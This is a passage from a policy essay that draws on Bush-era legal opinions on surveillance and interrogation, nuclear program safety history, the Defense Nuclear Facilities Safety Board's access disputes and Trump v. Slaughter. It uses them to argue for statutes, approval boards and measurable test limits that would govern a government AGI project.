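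In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalled thinking of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the Justice Department's two top officials left rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Posner and Vermeule would see this as a president avoiding a political disaster in an election year. But Bush's officials were prepared to resign over a statute, and it's hard to imagine them doing so over an internal order that he could have rewritten the same day.

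Bush gave way exactly four months after Goldsmith got access. The program had been running for more than two years by then, and for most of that time only one lawyer at OLC had been able to read the opinions.

### What continued, and under what law

The officials had objected to only part of the program. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the main activity that stopped was the bulk collection of Internet metadata. The wiretaps and the collection of phone records continued.

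In May 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion with a narrower theory. Days after the attacks, Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and they argued that this authorization included wiretapping them. Unlike Yoo, they could say Congress had permitted the surveillance. But Congress had allowed only 15 days of wiretaps after a full declaration of war, so it would be odd for it to allow years of them under a more limited authorization that didn't mention wiretaps. The opinion was secret, so nobody could make this objection in public until the government released much of its reasoning in January 2006.

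The surveillance court gradually took over authorizing the collection. On July 14, 2004, Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved a new version of the Internet collection, with limits on how analysts could search the data. The phone records collection stayed under presidential authority until news reports prompted the government to seek a court order. The New York Times revealed the wiretaps in December 2005, and USA Today reported on the phone records on May 11, 2006. The government applied for the order on May 23, and the court granted it the next day.

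The wiretaps were placed under court orders on January 10, 2007. That spring another judge, Roger Vinson, refused to renew the main order because it let NSA staff, instead of a judge, decide whether there was probable cause. He suggested that Congress reconsider the law. His narrower replacement order sharply cut the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses the NSA could monitor, and in August Congress passed a temporary law restoring that power. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 gave the government more authority over international communications than the wiretap program Bush had acknowledged, and gave phone companies immunity from lawsuits over their help.

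The surveillance continued after the correction, but a court could now enforce limits on it, which no judge could have done under the presidential authorizations. In January 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking phone records every day against a list of numbers that didn't meet the required standard. In March it barred the agency from searching the records without case-by-case approval, except to prevent an imminent threat to life.

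But the court's own readings were secret too. It had approved the phone collection under a provision for business records "relevant" to an investigation, accepting that practically everyone's records were relevant. After Snowden revealed this, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never authorized the collection, and Congress ended bulk collection that year. If a secret court's mistaken reading doesn't count as correction, then correction took 14 years for phone records.

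We also have some evidence about what the government would have lost by obeying FISA. Nobody had systematically studied the program's value when Cheney spoke of it saving thousands of lives. An FBI study later examined a sample of the program's leads up to the end of 2005 and found that 1.2 percent had contributed significantly to finding terrorists or their activity in the country. A second study, covering August 2004 to January 2006, found no such contributions. Mueller still considered the program useful, and Hayden believed it would have caught two of the September 11 hijackers had it existed in time. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work.

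### The interrogation opinions

The 1994 torture statute makes it a crime for an American official abroad to deliberately inflict severe physical or mental pain on a prisoner. In the summer of 2002, the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. On August 1, Bybee signed two OLC opinions that Yoo had largely written.

The first opinion redefined the crime by counting physical pain as severe only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, a standard that Yoo adapted from laws on emergency medical benefits. The opinion added that the statute would be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president had ordered in wartime. The second opinion applied this definition to ten techniques and approved all of them. They included sleep deprivation, confinement in a box and waterboarding, in which interrogators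 pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to produce the sensation of drowning.

In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a classified review. He found that interrogators had waterboarded prisoners far more often, and with much more water, than the CIA had told OLC. They had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. Others had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, which no OLC opinion allowed. The CIA had not waterboarded anyone for over a year by then, so the review did not end the practice.

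The first opinion leaked to the press in June 2004. Goldsmith withdrew it that month and submitted his resignation at the same time, so that the White House could hardly reverse him without making it look as though he had resigned in protest. But he left the second opinion, on the techniques themselves, in place. In December OLC published a replacement for the first opinion that called torture abhorrent and dropped the comparison with organ failure. OLC added in a footnote that the techniques it had already approved would still be legal.

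In May 2005, OLC secretly approved the techniques again, individually and in combination. Comey objected and told colleagues that they would be ashamed when the world learned of the opinions. This time neither the attorney general nor the FBI director backed him by threatening to resign, and OLC issued the opinions.

In December 2005, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world. That included the CIA's prisons abroad, where OLC had said a treaty ban on such treatment did not apply. The CIA suspended the techniques. But the act limited only the Defense Department to the methods listed in the Army's interrogation manual. For the CIA, the test was whether treatment would violate the Constitution, which often meant whether it "shocks the conscience", and lawyers could argue that harsh treatment is less shocking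 when more lives are at stake.

The Supreme Court increased the legal risk for interrogators in June 2006. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, it ruled that the system for the military trial of Osama bin Laden's driver was unlawful. It rejected the argument that the authorization of force had implicitly changed the law on such trials, and said in a footnote that a president may not disregard limits that Congress properly places on his war powers. It also held that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits cruel and humiliating treatment, protected al-Qaeda prisoners. Violating that article was then a federal crime.

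In September Bush acknowledged the secret prisons and moved 14 prisoners to the military's detention center at Guantánamo Bay. In October Congress narrowed the crime retroactively to 1997. OLC then approved six techniques in July 2007, finding that they satisfied the Detainee Treatment Act, and the CIA used its methods on one more prisoner until November. On January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, President Barack Obama ordered the CIA to follow the Army manual and told interrogators not to rely on the Bush-era opinions. The executive order was easy to revoke, but in 2015 Congress put the requirement to follow the manual into a statute.

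The Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation in December 2014. The committee found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, that the techniques were not an effective way to get information, and that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate facts. In its reply, the CIA conceded serious management failures and some inaccurate statements but denied a systematic effort to mislead. It maintained that prisoners subjected to the techniques had provided valuable intelligence, and said nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it.

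The dispute over effectiveness may never end, but both sides agree that OLC depended on the CIA for its facts. Yoo's surveillance opinions similarly relied on a poor description of what the NSA was doing. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch because few people can read the opinion and notice that the program it describes differs from the actual one.

The opinions did protect people. A Justice Department prosecutor investigated the interrogations and closed the last cases in 2012 without bringing charges. The department's ethics office concluded that Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled it in 2010 and found only poor judgment.

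### How long correction took

| Practice | Began | Ended or came under law | Time to correction | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk Internet metadata | October 2001 | Stopped March 2004; resumed under a court order that July | About 2½ years | The president, facing resignations |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | Court order, May 2006 | 4 years 7 months | The surveillance court, after press reports |
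| Wiretaps | October 2001 | Court orders, January 2007 | 5 years 3 months | The surveillance court; Congress later widened the power |
| Harsh interrogation | August 2002 | Last use November 2007; order of January 2009 | 5 years 3 months to the last use, almost 6½ years to the order | The CIA, then a new president |

The CIA's last known use of the techniques was in November 2007, but the legal approval remained, and in March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have limited the agency to the techniques in the Army manual. January 2009 is therefore the better date for the correction.

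The two statutes outlasted the opinions, which supports Goldsmith's belief that law can constrain. But even the fastest correction in the table would be too slow for an AGI project whose critical period lasts one year. Officials inside the program acted fastest, once the right ones had access.

### The boat strikes

In September 2025, American forces began destroying boats that the government said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a statement by the ACLU, one of the groups suing to obtain the OLC opinion behind the strikes.

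The opinion is still secret. According to press accounts from late 2025, it treats the strikes as part of an armed conflict with drug cartels, in which the military may kill smugglers as it would enemy soldiers, and it assures those taking part in the strikes that they are safe from prosecution. NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the military command responsible had disagreed beforehand and that higher officials overruled the objection.

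The administration also reinterpreted the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which normally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. As the deadline approached, the head of OLC told members of Congress that the strikes did not count as hostilities because they put no American troops in danger. President Obama had publicly made a similar argument about bombing Libya in 2011.

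On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the government's claims that it could withhold the opinion as internal deliberation or as a lawyer's advice to a client (Klasfeld, 2026, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*). The Defense Department had treated the opinion as its effective law on the strikes, and an agency generally can't keep its working law secret. Engelmayer had not yet decided whether the opinion was protected as advice to the president, and he gave the government until October 14 to hand it over so that he could read it in private. At that point the administration had not yet explained how the strikes were legal, according to *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (ABC News, 2026).

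The dispute was still unresolved on November 21, when Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC* that the ACLU was asking the judge to reject the remaining arguments for secrecy. On December 1, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that a united Congress could end the killings through the annual defense authorization act. If the strikes are unlawful, as many outside lawyers think, they have already gone uncorrected for more than 15 months.

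### Writing a statute that is harder to empty

An AGI safety statute should state that it applies to military and intelligence projects, in war as well as peace, and that a later law changes it only by naming it. FISA had quite strong language of this kind. Yoo got around it by leaving some of it out of his analysis, but Philbin and Goldsmith relied on it when they refused to go along, so it was worth having. Requiring later laws to name the statute would also make it harder to claim that a general authorization of force permits violating it.

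Congress could also provide that no legal opinion exempts a training run until the head of OLC, a second OLC lawyer and the project's general counsel have all read it. The engineers in charge would sign a description of the run, and the opinion would cover only what they described. This would add perhaps half a dozen readers, all with security clearances, so the risk to secrecy seems small.

Existing law has a gap that Congress would need to close. Since 2002 the attorney general has had to report to Congress when the executive branch decides not to follow a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional. A lawyer can avoid the report by using the first half of Yoo's argument, that the statute, properly read, doesn't apply. Senators Russ Feingold and Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill in 2008 that would have covered such readings too, but it never became law.

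Executive branch lawyers object that officials will stop asking for candid advice if Congress may read it. Officials could instead ask for advice orally, or take the question to a friendlier lawyer, as Bush did when he had Gonzales sign in Comey's place. The best answer is probably to make an untested run a crime unless a properly reviewed written opinion covers it. The project's managers would then have their own reasons to insist on one.

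## Decide who can stop the work

Prosecutors can act only after an untested run has started. Preventing it requires someone who can refuse that day and whose refusal the project must obey. Since 1942, American and British nuclear programs have given that authority to different people, and sometimes to nobody.

### Doctors at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, took ordinary workplace safety seriously. By the Army's figures, the project had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62 percent below private industry's.

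Groves gave radiation, a newer problem, to a medical section under Stafford Warren, a radiologist, and Louis Hempelmann led a health group at Los Alamos. Both groups measured doses and recommended limits, but they worked for the people who had to deliver the bomb.

Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, a Los Alamos doctor named James Nolan brought Groves a plan for dealing with radioactive fallout. Groves was worried about leaks and reportedly asked whether Nolan was a Hearst propagandist, but he agreed to keep soldiers ready to evacuate people nearby. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, preferred a slightly later date, but President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and Groves wanted a result by then. The test went ahead on July 16. Fallout fell on ranches to the northeast, and the Army evacuated nobody. Five days later, Warren told Groves that a similar test would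 need a site with no people within 150 miles.

The laboratory's first two fatal radiation accidents happened after Japan had stopped fighting. On the night of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it came to a chain reaction. Only a guard was in the room with him. Daghlian dropped a brick onto the core and died 25 days later. The laboratory set up a committee to review such experiments and began requiring at least two people, two radiation instruments and an emergency plan.

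On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin showed colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He had removed the spacers that kept a beryllium shell from closing around the core, and he was holding the gap open with a screwdriver when it slipped. He died nine days later. Seven other people were in the room, which more than satisfied the two-person rule, but none of them had the job of stopping the experiment, and Slotin was more experienced at this work than almost anyone who might have objected. The laboratory stopped assembling cores by hand and switched to remote-controlled machines only after this accident.

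An AGI project could easily copy the two-person rule and get just as little from it. A second engineer who has to be present at a risky training run will probably keep quiet if they work for the first.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and license private nuclear power. The commission relied on a group of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for safety advice. Edward Teller, who had chaired its predecessor, later wrote that the group was unpopular.

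In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a design that makes more fuel than it uses. A small reactor of this type had partly melted in Idaho less than two months earlier. On June 6, the committee told the commission that there wasn't yet enough information to be sure the Fermi reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

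The commission approved construction on August 4. It withheld the committee's letter from the public and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence. Members of Congress knew about the warning because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, had mentioned it in budget testimony.

The commission argued in its defense that it had approved only construction and that the companies would have to settle the safety questions before they could get a license to operate. When labor unions sued, the Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side, since "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" An AGI project would be under the same pressure if it built a data center for tens of billions of dollars before anyone decided whether training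 the model was safe.

The Fermi reactor partly melted in October 1966 after a metal plate came loose and blocked the coolant. The plate was part of a late addition meant to make the reactor safer. The accident injured nobody, so it supports the committee's doubts about the design more than its fears about harm to Detroit.

Congress had already responded to the withheld letter in 1957 by writing the committee into law, requiring it to review every application for a power reactor, and making its reports public, except for classified parts. The committee still couldn't stop a reactor, but the commission could no longer overrule it in private.

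But the law covered only the committee's reports, and the commission still had two jobs. In 1965, researchers updating its study of the worst possible reactor accident found that the damage could be much greater than the commission had said in 1957. The commission didn't release their work until 1973. The next year, Congress abolished the commission and gave civilian licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to the agency that later became part of the Energy Department, which continued to judge its own safety.

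### Three deaths in Idaho

The Army and the Navy both developed reactors in the 1950s, each in partnership with the same commission. The Army wanted small reactors to power remote radar stations. Its prototype, SL-1, ran at the commission's test site in Idaho.

On the night of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting SL-1's control rods after a holiday shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches, but one of them raised it about 20. Within milliseconds the reactor's power surged and the water around the core exploded into steam. All three men died. Nobody knows why he pulled the rod so far, but the designers had built a reactor that one person could set off by lifting a single rod by hand.

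SL-1 had also been in poor condition for months. The operators knew that its rods often stuck and that the boron strips, which absorbed neutrons to help control the reaction, were corroding and falling off. The commission owned the reactor, a national laboratory had designed it, a contractor called Combustion Engineering managed it, and military crews ran the shifts, with no contractor supervisor present that night. The commission's investigators criticized this division of responsibility. Any of these organizations could have argued for shutting SL-1 down, but each could assume that another was satisfied with it.

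### How Naval Reactors works

From 1949, Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover headed both the commission's naval reactor branch and the matching office in the Navy, so he could write a request as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official.

Rickover was also working to a tight deadline. In 1950, he set January 1955 as the date for the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, to be ready for sea, although nobody had yet built a reactor that could drive a ship. In September 1954, a small steam pipe burst while the submarine was at the shipyard. The builders had used weaker pipe than the design required, and their records didn't show where else they had put it. As Hewlett and Duncan describe in *Nuclear Navy* (1974), Rickover had them tear out and replace all the suspect pipe. The repairs delayed the sea trials, but *Nautilus* still got under way on nuclear power on January 17,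 1955. This is a clear case of a rule that held under deadline pressure, enforced by the person responsible for the deadline.

When Rickover retired in early 1982, President Reagan put the arrangement into Executive Order 12344. Congress gave it the force of law in 1984, so a later president can't revoke it alone. The main terms are:

- One director heads the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department, and has direct access to both secretaries.
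- The office is responsible for a reactor from research and design through operation, repair and final disposal, and it sets and enforces the safety standards.
- The director serves for eight years, and the two secretaries must agree before they can end the term early.

The long term and the long responsibility support each other. A director of Naval Reactors will probably still be in the job when a weak weld cracks, while a manager on a two-year posting can leave the problem to a successor. The office also doesn't command the ships, so if an admiral wants a submarine at sea and its reactor needs repairs, the director can refuse without missing a target of their own.

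By the Navy's count, its nuclear ships have traveled more than 170 million miles, and their reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The record is impressive, but the Navy compiles the figures itself and keeps much of the program secret.

An office that can stop a machine also has to consider what happens to the people who depend on it. The Navy doesn't blame a reactor accident for either of its two nuclear submarine losses, but caution about the reactor may have contributed to the loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people on board. Naval investigators thought that a leak had probably caused the reactor to shut down, and the procedures at the time didn't allow the crew to restore power quickly. Naval Reactors later introduced a faster restart.

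### Other explanations for the Navy's record

Rickover himself is the most obvious alternative explanation for the Navy's safety record. He interviewed officers personally, demanded constant reports and frightened people into checking their work. But the record has continued for almost 45 years since he left, longer than the 33 years he was in charge. The Navy evidently didn't need him to keep the office going, though it may have needed him to create it, and an AGI project can't count on finding someone like him.

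He also showed the danger of giving one person so much authority. In July 1981, at 81, he directed a test on the new submarine *La Jolla* during which the crew briefly lost control of its depth. Nobody on board was in a good position to overrule him.

Money must have helped the Navy too. It was building a fleet and could afford full-scale prototypes, long training and expensive parts, while the Army's program was small. But a small budget doesn't explain why the Army kept SL-1 in service. It was a test and training reactor that no radar station relied on, and shutting it down until someone fixed the rods would have cost very little.

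The third explanation is that the Navy had an easier job. This is partly true, because the Army needed reactors that a handful of people could assemble and run in the Arctic, whereas the Navy could use large crews and build nearly the same design repeatedly. But Rickover chose some of that simplicity. The second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled with liquid sodium. After the reactor leaked, Rickover replaced it with a water-cooled one and gave up on sodium.

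The Soviet navy also ran nuclear-powered submarines, and its safety record was much worse than the U.S. Navy's. In July 1961, a cooling failure on the submarine K-19, which had no proper backup system, killed eight of the crew within weeks. In 1985, a reactor explosion during refueling near Vladivostok killed ten people. These accidents make it hard to believe that naval reactors are easy to run safely. But they don't prove that Rickover's organization was the reason for the better American record, since the Soviet Union also had different technology and weaker quality control.

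Naval Reactors is good evidence that a program can be fast and safe while judging its own work, but it is only one case. An AGI project could copy its structure by making one office responsible for each model from the first training run until the project deletes it. The expertise would be harder to copy. Rickover's engineers knew how to recognize a sound pipe, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AGI, so a director with the same authority would have less basis for refusing to let work continue.

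### The filters at Windscale

Britain's first plutonium reactors, at Windscale on the northwest coast of England, blew air over hot graphite and uranium and sent it up two chimneys. During construction John Cockcroft, the physicist who directed the separate research center at Harwell, insisted on filters to catch radioactive dust. Christopher Hinton's engineers, who had to build the reactors on time, had already started on the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top, about 400 feet up. People at the site called them Cockcroft's Folly.

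On October 10, 1957, the staff discovered that one of the reactors was on fire. They put it out with water the next day. The filters kept the accident from being considerably worse by catching much of the radioactive dust, though not the gases. The government still had to ban milk from about 200 square miles of farmland because of radioactive iodine. Later researchers estimated that the release might eventually cause between a few dozen and a few hundred cancers.

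The fire started during a routine heating of the graphite to release energy that had built up in it. According to Lorna Arnold's history *Windscale 1957*, the site was short of experienced staff and under pressure to make material for Britain's hydrogen bomb, and the operators had neither a detailed manual for the procedure nor enough instruments in the right places. A more independent safety officer might have stopped the heating, but only by recognizing the danger while the instruments were misleading everyone else, whereas the filters were already in place.

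Cockcroft could insist because he had enormous scientific prestige and wasn't responsible for Hinton's schedule. He also spoke up early, when a change was expensive but still possible. Involving an independent expert at that stage seems better than waiting until a fire has started. For an AGI project, the equivalent might be a physical limit on the data center's outside connections, which an independent expert would have to get into the design before the building was finished.

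Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report of the official inquiry secret, and the government released it only in 1988. Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate in 1959 but exempted the authority that ran Windscale.

### A board that can only advise

By the 1980s, the plants that made American nuclear weapons were in bad shape, and the government had spent the Cold War shielding them from outside oversight to keep production high (Arms Control Association, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*, 2026). In September 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an expert adviser, but left the energy secretary in charge of both running and regulating the plants. The law still calls the secretary their "operator and regulator" (quoted in Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026).

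The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. The secretary can reject it, but must do so publicly and in writing. If the board thinks a threat is imminent or severe, it sends the recommendation to the president. The board can't fine anyone or order a plant to close, and it has no authority over weapon design.

Advice has sometimes been enough to stop work. In June 2013, after the board's staff and others had reported weak controls against accidental chain reactions, the director of Los Alamos paused most work in its plutonium building. The laboratory took more than three years to restart everything. But the department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation to better protect workers at a tritium plant in South Carolina, and the board could only ask for a yearly progress report. On April 29, the board wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that the latest report, due that month, hadn't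 arrived (DNFSB, 2026).

### Eight refusals in six months

An adviser also needs access to information. On July 1, 2025, the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months. In a report dated July 10, 2026, the DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials since January and called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history."

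Several of the denials followed a memo of March 10, 2026, which the board attached to its April letter. Greg Sosson, who wrote the slides on the board's history, signed it with James McConnell of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes the weapons. They reminded field offices that the board was only advisory and told them not to share drafts of new safety standards. Employees who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

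The statute gives the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The secretary may refuse only people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The memo relied partly on a clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. It left out the next sentence, which entitles the board to any information about those weapons that it needs for its work. John Yoo's surveillance opinion had a similar omission.

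The department had already claimed much the same power in a 2018 order, and Congress responded by amending the law through the fiscal 2020 defense act. The department then revised its order and signed an agreement with the board in 2022. Under the 2026 memo, staff are to follow the memo wherever it conflicts with the department's existing orders.

The department has some reasonable points. The board has no authority over non-nuclear or non-defense buildings, and a site like Nevada has many. Officials may also discuss a draft more frankly if outsiders won't see it, though the statute already prohibits the board from publishing such material. In the memo, Sosson and McConnell said the department put the utmost importance on safety.

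The refusals have held up a safety review at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers use electrical testers on nuclear weapons as they assemble and dismantle them. A stray current could be very dangerous, and the board's staff asked for 33 documents so they could review the testers. On March 11, the day after the date on the memo, the NNSA paused its help while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. As of July, the board had been unable to carry out the review. The NNSA also approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety regulations for two projects at Pantex, then refused to show the board the technical reviews behind them.

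The department had stopped using the system through which the board and its own safety experts commented on draft rules, so officials were rewriting safety directives without that check. The board had asked for the secretary's memo on dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, but the department never sent it. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on November 23, 2026, that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, where the NNSA experiments with plutonium.

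### One member out of five

The board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), it hasn't been fully staffed since before the Covid pandemic. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Joyce Connery, its former chair, retired. Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). Her term ends in October 2027.

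Congress accidentally made the shortage of board members worse. The GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the 2020 defense act, which strengthened the board's access, also stopped most members from staying on after their terms. Summers could have stayed if this had helped preserve a quorum, but the Weapons Complex Monitor pointed out that the board had no quorum to preserve. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association was still criticizing the White House for not nominating enough members.

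According to The Spokesman-Review, Congress's auditors had warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only nonbinding advice. Its formal recommendations aren't binding either, but the secretary has to answer them in public, while nobody has to answer a letter from one member. Lee and the staff have continued some of the work, including evaluations of the Los Alamos plutonium building (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But the board told Wright that some department officials had cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for ignoring its requests. If a president can leave the seats empty and the department can then treat the board as unable to act, they can sideline it without anyone firing a member or repealing the law.

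The public can also see less. In July, the board suspended many of its routine reports on the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissal

The usual way to protect a safety official is to let the president dismiss them only for a good reason. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had this protection under a statute that allowed the president to fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired two members without accusing them of any of these. He told them that keeping them on didn't fit his administration's priorities. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

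She lost on June 29, 2026, when six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. Otherwise, he argued, voters wouldn't know whom to blame when an agency did badly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution's text doesn't mention dismissal.

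The decision treats some officials differently from others. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains much of what the decision settled and what it left open.

| Officials | Can Congress protect them from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | No |
| Members of other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue | Probably not |
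| Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank | Yes, under *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day |
| Members of bodies that only investigate and inform | Undecided |
| Lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints | Undecided |

An AGI safety board that could order the project to stop a training run would almost certainly be exercising executive power, and the president could fire its members for using it. If the board could only investigate and report, Congress might be able to protect its members from being fired, but the project could ignore them. Roberts cited an earlier case which suggested that purely investigative work may count as helping Congress. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still might not qualify, because it advises the energy secretary and the department describes it as part of the executive branch. A new board would have a better argument for protection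 if it reported to Congress.

The Naval Reactors arrangement would probably survive a legal challenge, since a president who wanted to remove the director could tell both secretaries to agree. The director is protected because two departments have to take part, and either secretary might ask why. A legal guarantee would be stronger, but a determined president might not respect it. Before the Court ruled, Trump had already dismissed dozens of commissioners with statutory protection, and many inspectors general.

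Roberts's concern about blame is serious. If a safety board that nobody could fire kept delaying an AGI project for bad reasons while another country pulled ahead, voters would have no way to correct it. But if the president could fire the whole board on the morning of a training run, the board wouldn't be a real check on the project.

### Require a yes

Congress still controls what happens when the safety body does nothing. The weapons plants keep working unless somebody stops them, so an empty board helps an official in a hurry. If the law instead prohibited any training run above a certain size until three members of a five-member board had signed an approval, an empty board would stop the project, and the president would have a good reason to fill the seats.

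This would also limit what a president gains by firing members who voted no. The president would still need three signatures, and the Senate would have to confirm the replacements. The law that lets presidents install acting officials generally doesn't cover boards of this kind. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies, and it lists quorum and supermajority requirements among Congress's remaining options. Such requirements, the Service also warns, can keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all, but a board that approves dangerous training runs is meant to cause some delay.

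But a hostile Senate could block a national project by refusing to confirm anyone. To prevent that, Congress could allow a presidential waiver as narrow as the one for unapproved drugs, covering a single named run. A president with a friendly Senate could also fill the board with people who would sign anything. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring technical qualifications and giving the minority party some of the seats, as it has done with other commissions, though neither would guarantee good judgment.

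## Set a measurable limit and a test that must be passed

A board that approves training runs needs a definite standard to apply. If the law requires members only to make sure a model is "safe", a member who wants to please the president can always approve it. A numerical limit is harder to get around, and so is a test gate, a stated test that a program must pass before it can continue. The United States has tried one or both in urgent programs to build nuclear weapons, missile defenses and Covid vaccines.

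### One in a million of what?

In the late 1950s, American bomb designers began sealing the nuclear core inside the weapon instead of keeping it separate until shortly before use. This made the weapons quicker to use, but it also meant a plane crash or a fire might set off a nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed that risk as a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive.

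Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Pentagon study of how much risk was acceptable. The study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs, which are less powerful.

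By the mid-1960s, a typical requirement for nuclear weapons limited the chance of an accidental detonation to one in a million, with no indication of whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, writes that this worried Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission. His concern was that if the figure applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000, the chance of an explosion somewhere would be about one in 100. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, told Walske they had meant one in a million per accident.

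On March 14, 1968, Walske issued limits that removed the ambiguity:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For 10,000 weapons, this comes to one in 100,000.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it may not exceed one in a million for each accident or exposure.

A third standard, issued that April and known as one-point safety, covers the conventional explosive around the core. To produce a nuclear explosion, this explosive must squeeze the core evenly, so it has to go off at several points at once. An accident would probably set it off at only one. The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a detonation at one point would produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The weapon's design must meet this limit without relying on any safety device.

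A limit for AI would need the same care about units. If a model gave ten million answers a day, a rate of one failure per million answers would mean about ten failures every day.

### Strong links and weak links

Walske wrote that he didn't expect the new limits to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. But Sandia's engineers soon found they didn't know how their safety devices behaved in an accident.

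A warning had already come in January 1961, when a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, stayed in the "safe" position. Many such switches responded to an ordinary 28-volt current, which a loose wire in a damaged plane could supply.

When Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts after 1968, they found that charred circuit boards could start conducting electricity where they were supposed to block it, so the wiring diagram couldn't be relied on to predict how a weapon would behave in a fire. By 1972 they had a new design, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, that depended much less on such predictions.

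The parts that set off the explosive sit behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through two switches called strong links. One requires a complicated signal from the crew, which an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate and which isn't stored in the weapon. The other requires conditions that match the weapon's intended flight, such as a particular acceleration or spin. The weapon also has a weak link, a part it can't fire without, such as a capacitor made to fail at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the barrier or the strong links do.

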